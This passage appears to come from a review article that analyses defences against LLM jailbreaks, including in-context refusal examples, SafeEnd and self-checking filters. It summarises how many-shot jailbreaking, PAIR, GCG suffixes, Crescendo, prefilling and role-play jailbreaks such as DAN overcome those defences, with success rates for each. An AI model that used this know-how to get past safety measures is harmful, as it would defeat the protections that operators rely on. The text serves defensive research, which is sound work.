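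Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found similar diminishing returns in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a certain personality, such as a psychopathic one, and measured how likely it was to answer a new yes-or-no question in character. The log-odds of an in-character answer grew as the number of examples raised to a power below 1, so later examples added less than earlier ones.

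In other respects their results support the mixture. They also added a vector associated with the personality to the model's internal activations. This shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount, as a change in λ would, and the shift added to the effect of the examples. A formula with four fitted numbers predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. The task was much simpler than refusal, though, since the model only had to choose between "yes" and "no".

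Wolf and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their theorem on protective prompts, the length of hostile text guaranteed to overcome a protective prompt grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Their estimates for Llama 2 13B, with a disagreeable personality as the unwanted behaviour, imply about one and a half hostile sentences for each protective one. In their test, a standard protective prompt delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence. A longer set of refusals helps the operator, but an attacker with a long enough prompt can still overcome it.

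### What the mixture leaves out

The first assumption, that requests carry no evidence, is strange for a theory about jailbreaks. A GCG suffix or a spy story is part of the user's request, and it succeeds by making harmful help more likely. In the mixture Wei and colleagues define, a request cannot have that effect. Their theory can account for attacks made of examples, but it can represent an attack such as PAIR only as an increase in λ that it does not explain.

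If an attack raised λ to 0.6, with Δ and ε as before, the bound would require three refusals instead of two. The same reasoning implies that if two attacks succeed equally often on an undefended model, adding the same refusals should reduce their success rates equally. On Vicuna, transferred GCG and PAIR were about equally successful without a defence, but two refusals stopped nearly all of the GCG attacks and few of the PAIR ones. The effect of the attack text must therefore depend on the examples around it, which the mixture does not account for. In Wolf and colleagues' version, any text in the prompt can change the weights. This is more realistic, but it still gives no way to calculate the effect of a particular jailbreak in advance.

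The change in the log-odds is a sum, so it also ignores the order of the examples, whereas real models respond differently when the same examples are rearranged. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian reasoning, but they argue that the useful question is how much accuracy models lose by departing from it. On simple prediction tasks they lost little. After 256 results from a biased coin, the lightly smoothed predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were only 0.02 bits per step worse than the ideal Bayesian ones. This shouldn't reassure an operator much, because a model may predict coin tosses almost perfectly and still refuse or comply depending on which example came last.

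How the examples are presented also matters. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed eight pieces of bad financial or sporting advice in the prompt, then asked unrelated questions to see whether those answers became harmful too. A Gemini model gave misaligned answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as earlier answers for the model to imitate than when the same words appeared as documents to consult. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. Several other models showed no difference between the two formats.

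In the mixture, Δ must depend on more than the words of an example. An example counts as evidence about behaviour mainly when the prompt presents it as behaviour to continue. Liu and colleagues tested this with bad advice, not refusals, but if it also holds for refusals, it favours ICD's usual format, which presents them as the model's own earlier turns.

Finally, the theorem covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't address over-refusal. Adding a third component that refuses everything, including harmless requests, suggests a possible cause. This component is about as likely as the safe one to produce a prompt full of refused harmful requests, so those examples do little to rule out indiscriminate refusal. An example of a harmless request with a helpful answer does rule it out, which may be why Xue and colleagues could reduce over-refusal by mixing the two kinds of examples.

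### Harmless and harmful examples in one prompt

What a model learns from seeing requests answered is the subject of a more recent experiment. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, filled prompts with examples in which the assistant always complied. In some the request was harmful, and in others it was an ordinary one. They then made a new harmful request and recorded whether the model complied. They compared three hypotheses:

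- Under the total-count hypothesis, the model learns a general rule of complying, so only the total number of examples matters.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, harmless examples make no difference, because an aligned model answers harmless requests anyway.
- Under the joint-count hypothesis, both kinds matter. Harmless examples may add to harmful compliance (amplification) or reduce it (dilution).

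When extended to harmless requests, the mixture predicts the harmful-count result. For example, a helpful answer about renewing a library card is about equally probable under both components. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0, so adding this example barely changes the odds.

Dai and Patel tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, drawing two different sets of examples for each request. The prompts held up to 128 examples, and a guard model called WildGuard decided whether each response was a refusal. To separate the effects of the two kinds, they fitted the equation

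ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ ln(*h* + 1) + β₂ ln(*b* + 1),

where *p* is the probability of complying with the harmful request, *h* is the number of harmful examples and *b* the number of harmless ones. A negative β₂ means dilution and a positive one means amplification. If β₂ is zero, harmless examples have no effect.

| Model | Harmful requests answered with no examples | β₂ | Effect of harmless examples |
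|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | Dilution |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | Dilution |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | None detected |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | Slight amplification |

The total-count hypothesis failed on every model. With the total held fixed, Llama, Gemma and OLMo generally complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose, so the two kinds of example are clearly not interchangeable for these three models. The evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, because its compliance barely changed and the difference disappeared when Dai and Patel replaced everyday requests with harmless rewrites of harmful ones.

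Only OLMo gave the result that the mixture predicts for the number of harmful examples. On Llama and Gemma, adding 31 harmless examples roughly halves the odds of harmful compliance, according to the fitted equation. In one condition, with 16 harmful examples and 48 harmless ones, Llama complied with fewer harmful requests than it did with no examples at all. Recency had a strong effect in other parts of the study, but it can't explain the dilution. Dai and Patel normally put the harmless examples first, so adding more of them did not move the harmful ones further from the request.

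Their explanation is that ordinary helpful exchanges strengthen a general character that is both helpful and harmless. The mixture model can account for this if such exchanges are slightly more probable under the safe component, but that assumption was added after seeing the result. The theorem gives no reason to expect the effect on Llama but not on OLMo.

A further test raises doubts about whether there is a single switch between two behaviours. Dai and Patel began every example answer with the word "Answer:" and looked for it in the new responses. Llama used it in 87% of its refusals, so it copied the examples' format but not their content. Gemma almost never used it when refusing, which is closer to the mixture, where a change of component changes the whole response.

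### What preference training changes

OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from successive stages of its training, so Dai and Patel could see when the effect of harmless examples disappeared. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates sample answers. In the next, direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. It then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

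After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, so harmless examples made harmful compliance more likely. The fitted equation predicts that 31 harmless examples would raise the odds of harmful compliance by more than a third. After DPO, the coefficient was −0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it remained so after the last training stage. The model seems to have treated any helpful exchange partly as a sign that it should comply with the next request, and to have stopped doing so after DPO.

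Harmless examples stopped having an effect after DPO, which suggests that training changed what the examples count as evidence for. If DPO had only lowered λ, the model would have started out safer, but harmless examples would still have pushed it in the same direction. However, Dai and Patel had intermediate versions of only one model and did not examine its internals for a cause.

Earlier work suggested that alignment mainly changes λ. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula based on Bayes' rule to the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The trained version started with a lower probability of harmful behaviour, but enough harmful examples still brought that behaviour back. They found a similar pattern in small models trained on artificial data, where modest amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly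 changed the starting weights. DPO also changed how probable the individual examples were under each behaviour, which is consistent with what happened to OLMo. Arora and colleagues do not conclude that language models are Bayesian, because formulas not based on Bayesian theory fitted the data about as well.

GPT-OSS-20B is harder to reconcile with the view that training only lowers λ, because its compliance stayed low even with 128 examples in the prompt. If each harmful example added 2 to the log-odds, 128 of them would add 256, enough to overcome any realistic starting value of λ. Even allowing for diminishing returns, the examples must affect this model much less than they affect Llama or Gemma. Dai and Patel suspect that its developers trained it specifically against long runs of harmful examples. In the mixture model, such training would reduce the Δ of harmful examples, and the attacker's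 bound is far more sensitive to Δ than to λ. Halving Δ doubles the number of examples required, while halving λ in the worked example adds about a third of an example.

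## How position, system prompts and long conversations change the effect

In most of Wei and colleagues' tests, a short request came right after one or two refusals. In real use, a system prompt often comes before the refusals, and a long conversation may come after them. Both can change how effective the refusals are.

Long prompts are a particular problem because they leave room for many-shot attacks, in which an attacker can add hundreds of harmful examples. The operator will usually include only a few example refusals, because they have to be chosen in advance and processed with every request.

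### Twenty refusals against 205 harmful examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested the attack mainly on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. On several tasks it never worked with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256. The improvement followed a power law. If *n* is the number of harmful examples and *P* the probability of a harmful answer, then on average

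−log *P* = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*.

The left side is large when a harmful answer is improbable, and it falls towards *K* as the attacker adds examples. *C* measures how far it has to fall, and α measures how fast it falls. Ordinary safety training raised *C* but did not reduce α, which makes the attack longer but does not prevent it. For instance, if α were 0.5 and *K* were zero, doubling *C* would quadruple the number of examples the attacker needs.

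The same team tested ICD against the attack by placing 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal from Claude 2.0, before attacks of up to 205 examples. Against 205-example attacks, the refusals cut the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%. A written warning placed before and after the user's text cut it to 2%. An operator could add more refusals for longer attacks, but Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to adjust a defence to the size of each attack.

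Unlike ICD, the warning was an instruction instead of a set of examples, and half of it came after the harmful question, so this comparison does not show why the warning worked so much better. Coming last does not always help. When Xie and colleagues split their Self-Reminder in two, the closing half did worst when used alone, though their prompts were much shorter.

Another of their experiments suggests that safety training can remove the benefit of ICD. They fine-tuned a model to give harmless answers even after up to ten harmful examples. Afterwards, a prompt full of refusals no longer made a harmless answer more likely, presumably because the model already gave such answers by default. Examples of harmful answers still made harmful answers more likely. The two kinds of example were tested in separate prompts, not against each other, but the results suggest that training may weaken the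 defender's examples more than the attacker's.

### Drift in the model's activations

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (May 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied how a many-shot attack changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent tokens. They recorded the activations at the end of a harmful request as they added more harmful examples before it. They then reduced each list to two numbers, using the two dimensions that best captured the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts.

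In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the internal representation of a request preceded by one harmful example fell among those of harmful prompts, and the model refused the request. With 2, 4 and 8 examples, the representation moved progressively closer to those of harmless prompts, and with 16 it was clearly on the harmless side. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model stops refusing because its representation of the request no longer resembles that of a harmful prompt.

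The results shift steadily as examples are added, which is good evidence that the examples have a cumulative effect. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because each example also makes the prompt longer and more repetitive. Putting 16 harmless examples before the same request would show how much of the shift comes from length and format alone, but Chen and colleagues report no such test.

### Context as temporary fine-tuning

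To explain the drift, they use a result from *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025). In each layer of a language model, the two main parts are attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network, which then processes that information. The context affects the network only by changing its input. *Learning without training* shows that a change in the network's weights could have produced the same output without the context.

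As an example with single numbers, suppose the attention part gives 2 without the context and 4 with it, and the network multiplies this by a weight of 3. With the context, the output is 3 × 4 = 12. Without the context, a weight of 6 would give the same output, since 6 × 2 = 12. The context therefore has the same effect as adding 3 to the weight.

In a real model, the inputs are vectors and the weights form a matrix *W*. If *a* is the attention output without the context and *a*′ the output with it, the smallest change that gives the same result is

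Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖².

Multiplying Δ*W* by *a* gives *W*(*a*′ − *a*), which is exactly what the context added. The stored weights never change. The formula describes a different calculation that would give the same output.

This equivalence is exact, but it holds for any context and even for an untrained model, so it does not show that the model is learning from its examples. Dherin and colleagues also write the changes as steps of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, but they point out that this means little because any series of changes can be written that way. They prove an exact match with real training only for a simplified kind of attention with specially chosen weights. The implied changes did resemble real fine-tuning in their experiments, but these used small models that predict the values of linear functions. *A Simple Generalisation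 of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory to a more realistic layer but tests it on the same kind of task, and leaves models trained on language to later work.

Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim, that having *N* harmful examples in a model's context is equivalent to fine-tuning the model on them. Their derivation defines the model's activations after the examples as those it would have after a training step on them. This definition implies that the activations move in the direction of training, but the definition itself needed proof. They could have fine-tuned Llama on the same examples and compared the two changes in activations, but they report no such comparison.

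Their formula also does not easily account for the observation it is meant to explain, because it averages the effects of the examples instead of adding them. Sixteen similar examples should therefore move the activations about as far as one does, unless the step size grows with the number of examples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is an approximation that leaves out details of the model's design and alignment training. It is probably best to treat the theory as an analogy that suggested a defence.

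### One refusal after the request

If harmful examples act like harmful training, a refusal might act like a training step in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues base their proposed defence, SafeEnd, on this idea. Its only example is a question about getting round a system's security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal, and it is the same for every model and request. SafeEnd puts this example at the end of the prompt, after the user's request, whereas ICD would put it at the start.

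Chen and colleagues compared SafeEnd with a version of ICD that used ten refusals, and used the guard model Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests for a many-shot attack listed as having 32 examples and for Crescendo, which escalates over a conversation.

| Model | Many-shot, no defence | Many-shot, ICD | Many-shot, SafeEnd | Crescendo, no defence | Crescendo, ICD | Crescendo, SafeEnd |
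|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 44.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% |

It is unclear how many examples were used for the undefended figures. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues report a rate of 63.5% for Llama with 64 examples, and rates for Qwen that rise from 22.0% with 32 examples to 39.5% with 256. The benefit to Qwen at 32 examples may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table. SafeEnd's own rates hardly changed with the length of the attack and stayed at about 4% or less on four models from 32 examples to 256.

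The most informative test moved the same refusal to different places in Llama's prompt.

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| End, after the request | 4.2% | 0.0% |

At the start of the prompt, one refusal lowered many-shot attack success by 5.5 points, and ICD's ten refusals lowered it by 8.5. Moving the single refusal to the end lowered it by 53.8 points. ICD's weakness here therefore seems to come mainly from where its refusals are placed, and adding more there would probably not help much.

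This result fits poorly with the theory that led to it. Chen and colleagues describe the refusal as cancelling the drift in the request's activations, but in these models a token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so a refusal placed after the request cannot change how the model represents the request. It can only affect what the model writes next. Their equation, like the mixture theorem, also adds the two effects without regard to order, so it doesn't explain why the same example works ten times better in one place than in another. A simpler explanation is that the model tends to continue the most recent pattern in its context.

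#### How the model gets back to the user's question

SafeEnd, oddly, puts its example refusal after the user's question. If a user asks how to renew a library card, the prompt continues with a question about security checks and a refusal to answer it, and the model must then answer the library card question. Chen and colleagues do not explain how the model does this, or how they mark the boundary between the example and the new answer.

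Scores on ordinary tasks show that the models usually answer the question instead of continuing to talk about security checks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama scored 78.1 without SafeEnd and 77.8 with it, and scores on the other tests fell by similarly small amounts.

The results are harder to interpret for prompts that contain an attack. A guard model will pass an irrelevant response as safe, so the low attack success rates could include replies that ignore the request as well as proper refusals. Irrelevant replies would matter little to an operator who only wants to stop harmful answers, but they would be a problem if long, innocent conversations also caused them. However, SafeEnd kept nearly all of its performance on two tests with long documents.

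#### Over-refusal, delay and adaptive attacks

The effect on harmless requests was also small. On XSTest, over-refusal rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% on Qwen. On OKTest, a similar set of harmless questions, it rose from 8.0% to 8.4% on Llama and from 1.6% to 3.2% on Qwen. MUSE, a defence that retrains the model, raised Llama's over-refusal rate on XSTest to 28.0%.

SafeEnd's figures are surprisingly good. In the medical trial by Xue and colleagues, putting the refusals last gave the best protection but also the most over-refusal. SafeEnd puts the refusal even later, after the question itself, yet it seems to add almost no over-refusal. Both results can be right because the models and the judging differ, but an operator should check the over-refusal rate before relying on SafeEnd.

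The extra delay was about 0.05 seconds on Llama with a 64-example prompt, compared with 0.3 seconds for ICD's ten examples. A defence that generates and ranks five possible responses took 7.5 seconds longer.

Chen and colleagues did not test SafeEnd against an attack designed to overcome it, and they leave more adaptive attackers to later work. Two of the attacks they used, Crescendo and X-Teaming, adapt to the model's replies, but neither was designed with SafeEnd in mind. The omission is serious because SafeEnd's example is fixed, like ICD's, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested failed against adaptive attacks.

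### Examples alongside a system prompt

Operators usually write a system prompt, and examples that help on their own may not help when combined with it. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this with two short prompts in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (February 2026). The role prompt described the model as a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, while the task prompt defined its task as giving helpful, accurate and safe responses. Both also included an instruction to refuse harmful requests.

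After the system prompt came no examples, three harmless questions with answers, or three harmful requests with refusals. The user's request came last. Wang and colleagues applied six ready-made jailbreaks to each of the 520 AdvBench requests:

- AIM, DAN and Evil Confident ask the model to play a character without rules.
- Prefix Rejection tries to control how the answer begins.
- Refusal Suppression tells the model not to use the language of refusal.
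- Poems puts the request into verse.

Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model from Alibaba, judged the responses. The main comparison covered four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B also ran in a reasoning mode, in which it writes out its thinking before it answers, and Wang and colleagues count this as a fifth model. They report the share of safe responses, and the table shows the corresponding attack success rates in percent.

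| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role + harmless | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + harmless | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-7B | 15.7 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 17.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 13.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 17.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 21.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 24.7 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 48.0 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 22.4 | 22.6 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

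The system prompts accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. Without examples, either prompt at least halved the success rate on every model except Llama-2, where the task prompt came close. Adding examples then had mixed effects. On Qwen-7B, examples of refusals cut the rate from 5.4% to 0.9% with the role prompt but raised it from 3.5% to 17.1% with the task prompt. Combining the task prompt with harmless examples did worse than no defence in two cases, one on Llama-2 and one on Qwen-7B.

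Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. However, their headline average for task prompts includes the reasoning mode, where examples did harm, while the one for role prompts leaves it out. The next table recalculates both averages from their results. It shows the change in attack success in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

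| Combination | Published average | All five | Without the reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role + harmless examples | −2.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| Role + refusals | −2.2 | +0.9 | −2.2 |
| Task + harmless examples | +6.6 | +6.6 | +7.0 |
| Task + refusals | +8.7 | +8.7 | +6.9 |

The published figure of −2.0 matches neither set and appears only if Llama-2 is left out as well. With all five included, the examples made almost no difference to the role prompt.

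The averages over all four request collections are similar. With the role prompt, harmless examples raised attack success by 0.6 points and refusal examples raised it by 0.9, with standard deviations of 3.1 and 5.4. With the task prompt, the increases were 3.0 and 4.0 points, with standard deviations of 7.6 and 5.4. The advice to combine role prompts with examples therefore has little support. The warning about task prompts has more support, but the effect varies so much between models that an operator would have to test it.

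Wang and colleagues' explanation for the difference is also doubtful. They argue that examples support the identity set up by a role prompt but draw attention away from the instructions in a task prompt. Yet the two prompts are about equally long, appear in the same place and contain similar instructions, so any loss of attention should affect both. Wang and colleagues also expect refusals to do more damage to a task prompt than harmless examples do, because the refusals are longer, but the harmless examples did more damage on Llama-2 and Qwen-7B.

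The study never tests examples without a system prompt, so it can't show whether ICD works by itself. But it does show that refusal examples can make a defended model less safe, which the mixture theorem doesn't allow.

#### The reasoning mode

Jailbreaks succeeded against Qwen3-8B 48.0% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 24.4% of the time when it didn't. With reasoning on, the role prompt lowered the success rate to 9.2%, but adding three example refusals raised it to 22.4%. Examples made the reasoning mode less safe in all four combinations.

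Wang and colleagues suggest that each step of reasoning gives the jailbreak another chance to influence the model, but they did not examine the reasoning to check this. The judge may also have contributed to the result if it read the reasoning as well as the answer, since a model can discuss a harmful request in some detail before refusing it. The combined tests cover only one small reasoning model, so the result may not carry over to the much larger reasoning models that companies now offer. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that results from older models, which answer immediately, apply to these larger models.

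### A trial in which ICD barely helped

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to state the purpose of a request before answering it, and compared this with several other defences, including ICD. Their version of ICD used two AdvBench requests with refusals written by Llama-3.1-8B. They tested it on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection.

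The attacks included PAIR, DeepInception and a stronger attack that combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search. PAIR and the random search ran with each defence in place. A prefilling attack, which supplies the opening words of a compliant answer, was possible only on the two open models. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Self-Reminder | ICD |
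|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88% | 48% | 91% |
| | DeepInception | 49% | 5% | 20% |
| | Random search | 90% | 82% | 91% |
| | Prefilling | 41% | 14% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| | DeepInception | 63% | 11% | 68% |
| | Random search | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| | Prefilling | 56% | 32% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98% | 74% | 94% |
| | DeepInception | 86% | 0% | 58% |
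| | Random search | 63% | 36% | 12% |

Yeo and colleagues call ICD the weakest of the defences they compared and note that it sometimes increased harm. The table does show increases, but they are only one to five points and could easily be chance with 100 requests. It shows more clearly that ICD failed to reduce PAIR's success and that Self-Reminder did better than ICD in ten of the eleven rows.

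The remaining row is an exception. On GPT-4.1-mini, ICD cut the random search attack's success rate from 63% to 12%, while Self-Reminder reduced it only to 36%. Some defences that retrain the model also did worse than ICD in some cases. One raised the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama from 41% to 75%.

The trial also showed a drawback that Wei and colleagues had not seen. ICD lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, by 27.4 points from 61.8. Self-Reminder lowered it by 34.1 points. ICD changed the model's scores on two other tests by less than half a point, and none of Llama's or Qwen's scores fell by more than 3 points. Yeo and colleagues give no reason for the drop. The model may have refused some of the questions, or a change in the format of its answers may have lowered the score.

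### Why the trials disagree

In the original trial, two example refusals cut PAIR's success by more than two-thirds on three of the four models. Yeo and colleagues found almost no effect on any of the models they tested. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of attacks. Yeo's team left out GCG, AutoDAN and attacks built from examples because these worked less than half the time on undefended models. That is reasonable for a study of the most dangerous attacks, but it excludes the transferred GCG suffixes that ICD had seemed to defend against best.

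Their version of PAIR was also hard to defend against. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the jailbreaks, and a request counted as broken if any of up to 45 attempts succeeded. If ICD halved the chance of success on each attempt from 20% to 10%, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 45 succeeded would fall only from almost 100% to 99%. ICD could therefore help against someone who tries once and still show no benefit in this test.

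The age of the models may matter too. All three models in the later trial refused every harmful request that came without a jailbreak, so they had little to learn from examples of plain refusals. The fine-tuning experiment by Anil and colleagues also suggests this. But age can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues found little benefit on Vicuna, one of the original models, and ICD's best result in the later trial was on the newest of the three models.

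Differences in judging are less likely to explain why ICD did so badly. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score harmfulness from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a successful attack, which should lower success rates. The choice of judge can still change which system looks better. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that Llama-3.1-8B looked the most vulnerable under a rule-based judge, while Mistral-7B did under a judge that assesses the content.

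The choice of examples may also matter. Yeo and colleagues used two refusals, Chen and colleagues ten, and Anil and colleagues twenty, but none of them searched for the best ones to use with ICD. Helm and colleagues did, and their examples made attacks much less successful but greatly increased over-refusal. Better examples might therefore have helped against PAIR. They would probably have helped less against the many-shot attack, because even the refusal that worked so well in SafeEnd had very little effect at the start of the prompt.

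## Asking the model to check its own response

A prompt can use a spy story to disguise a request for instructions on forging a library card, but a useful answer still has to contain those instructions, where a response check has access to them.

Checking the response afterwards has two other advantages. The model can read the whole response when checking it, whereas it had to commit to an opening before writing the rest. Also, the attacker writes the request directly but can influence the response only through the model.

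A self-check gives this job to the same model that a jailbreak has just succeeded against, in the hope that the model will detect harm in a finished text even though it failed to refuse the request.

### Defining harm and enforcing the definition

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) splits a defence into a definition of the outputs it should prevent and a mechanism that enforces the definition. A defence can fail because its definition misses something harmful, or because an attacker gets a forbidden output past the mechanism.

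To test enforcement alone, they chose an unambiguous definition, under which an output is forbidden if it contains the word "purple". They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions likely to elicit the word, such as what colour red and blue make, and trained three models of about 7 billion parameters to avoid it. After the better of two training methods, the models never used the word in answers to plain test questions, but they used it more than 96% of the time when GCG suffixes were added. Further training on such suffixes stopped new ones optimised against the models before this retraining, but suffixes optimised against the retrained models worked at least 91% of the time.

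They also tried a version of ICD that places four questions about purple, each followed by a refusal, before the user's question. Adaptive attacks against it succeeded 93% of the time on Vicuna and every time on the other two models. Two defences that paraphrase or screen the prompt also failed against most adaptive attacks.

A program that searches each finished answer for "purple" would stop all of these attacks. This is a strong argument for checking outputs, but it depends on a definition that a line of code can apply, and "harmful" has no such definition.

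Kim and colleagues use two real classifiers to show how much the definition matters. DecodingTrust, a safety benchmark, measures toxicity with an automatic scorer called Perspective. When they also used Perspective as the output filter, measured toxicity fell to zero on five models, which is inevitable when the filter and benchmark share a definition. Performance on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, did not change. But when they used the HarmBench classifier as the filter, the system rejected 64% of a model's answers to the same harmless SQuAD questions.

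### LLM Self Defense

A self-check relies on the model's own idea of what counts as harmful. Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) proposed an early and very simple version in *LLM Self Defense*.

1. The model answers the user's request as usual.
2. The operator's software puts the response, without the request, into a new prompt that asks whether the text contains harmful content.
3. A fresh instance of the same model, or a different model, answers yes or no.
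4. The software releases the response after a "no" and replaces it with a refusal after a "yes".

They tested this with GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each. They also compared asking the question before and after the text.

| Checker | Writer of the response | Harmful responses caught, question last | Harmless responses flagged, question first | Harmless responses flagged, question last |
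|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 80% | 38% |

When the prompt began with the question of whether the response was harmful, Llama 2 flagged even the steps for opening a spreadsheet. Moving the question to the end of the prompt removed most of these errors on Llama 2's own responses, but Llama 2 still flagged over a third of GPT-3.5's harmless responses.

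Phute and colleagues showed that a model can recognise blatant harm in text it has just written, but their test was too small and too easy to support their conclusion that the method reduces attack success to "virtually 0". One miss in 50 is compatible with a true miss rate of around 10%. They also hand-picked explicitly harmful Llama 2 responses, could not get GCG to work, and did not attack the checker.

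Later designs keep the second look but change what the checker reads or what it has to do.

| Design | What the checker reads | What it does | What the user receives if the check finds harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | The response | Says whether it is harmful | A refusal |
| Repetition | The response | Tries to copy it | A refusal |
| Backtranslation | The response, then a request inferred from it | Answers the inferred request | A refusal |
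| Revision | The request and the response | Criticises and rewrites the response | The rewritten response |
| Answer-Then-Check | The request and a summary of the planned answer | Compares the summary with safety rules | Usually a refusal |

### Repeating the response

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it may give the model little practice at labelling text as harmful. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024), in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, therefore ask the model to repeat its own response. The model should repeat a harmless response almost word for word and refuse to repeat a harmful one.

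To tell a copy from a refusal, they use BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Identical texts score 1. If *y* is the response and *y*′ the attempted copy, the system blocks *y* when

BLEU(*y*, *y*′) < *t*.

Raising the threshold *t* catches more harmful responses but also blocks more harmless ones. On Llama 2 7B, copies of harmless responses scored 0.95 on average and attempts to copy harmful ones scored 0.44, which leaves a wide gap in which to set the threshold.

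The test used 552 harmless instructions and 484 harmful responses from Llama 2. With both checks set to catch 90% of the harmful responses, the yes-or-no question flagged 24.8% of the harmless ones and PARDEN flagged 2.0%. The yes-or-no question did much worse here than in Phute and colleagues' own trial, where Llama 2 caught 98% of the harmful responses and flagged 9% of the harmless ones.

About half of PARDEN's advantage over the yes-or-no question comes from the change of task, and the rest comes from a few example repetitions in PARDEN's prompt, which the yes-or-no question did not have. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each method separates harmful from harmless responses using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The yes-or-no question scored 0.92, PARDEN without examples 0.94, and PARDEN with examples 0.96.

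The model reads the whole response but only needs to copy the first 60 tokens. Stopping there worked slightly better than copying all of it, because small copying errors build up in long texts.

### Inferring the request from the response

The backtranslation method tries to recover the plain request behind a disguised one. Given an answer to the spy story, a model might guess that the user had asked, "How do I forge a library card?" An aligned model is much more likely to refuse that request. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as follows.

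1. The target model answers the original request. If it refuses, the process stops there.
2. A second model, which can be small, reads only the response and guesses the request. If several requests would fit, its instructions are to give the most harmful.
3. The target model calculates how probable the start of its response would be if the guess had been the real request. If the probability is too low, the guess is probably wrong and the system releases the response.
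4. Otherwise, the target model answers the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. If it complies, the user gets the original response.

Step 3 averages the log-probability of the first *N* tokens and compares the average with a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set at −2, or a typical probability of about 14% per token. The step protects harmless requests from bad guesses, but a bad guess also lets a harmful response through.

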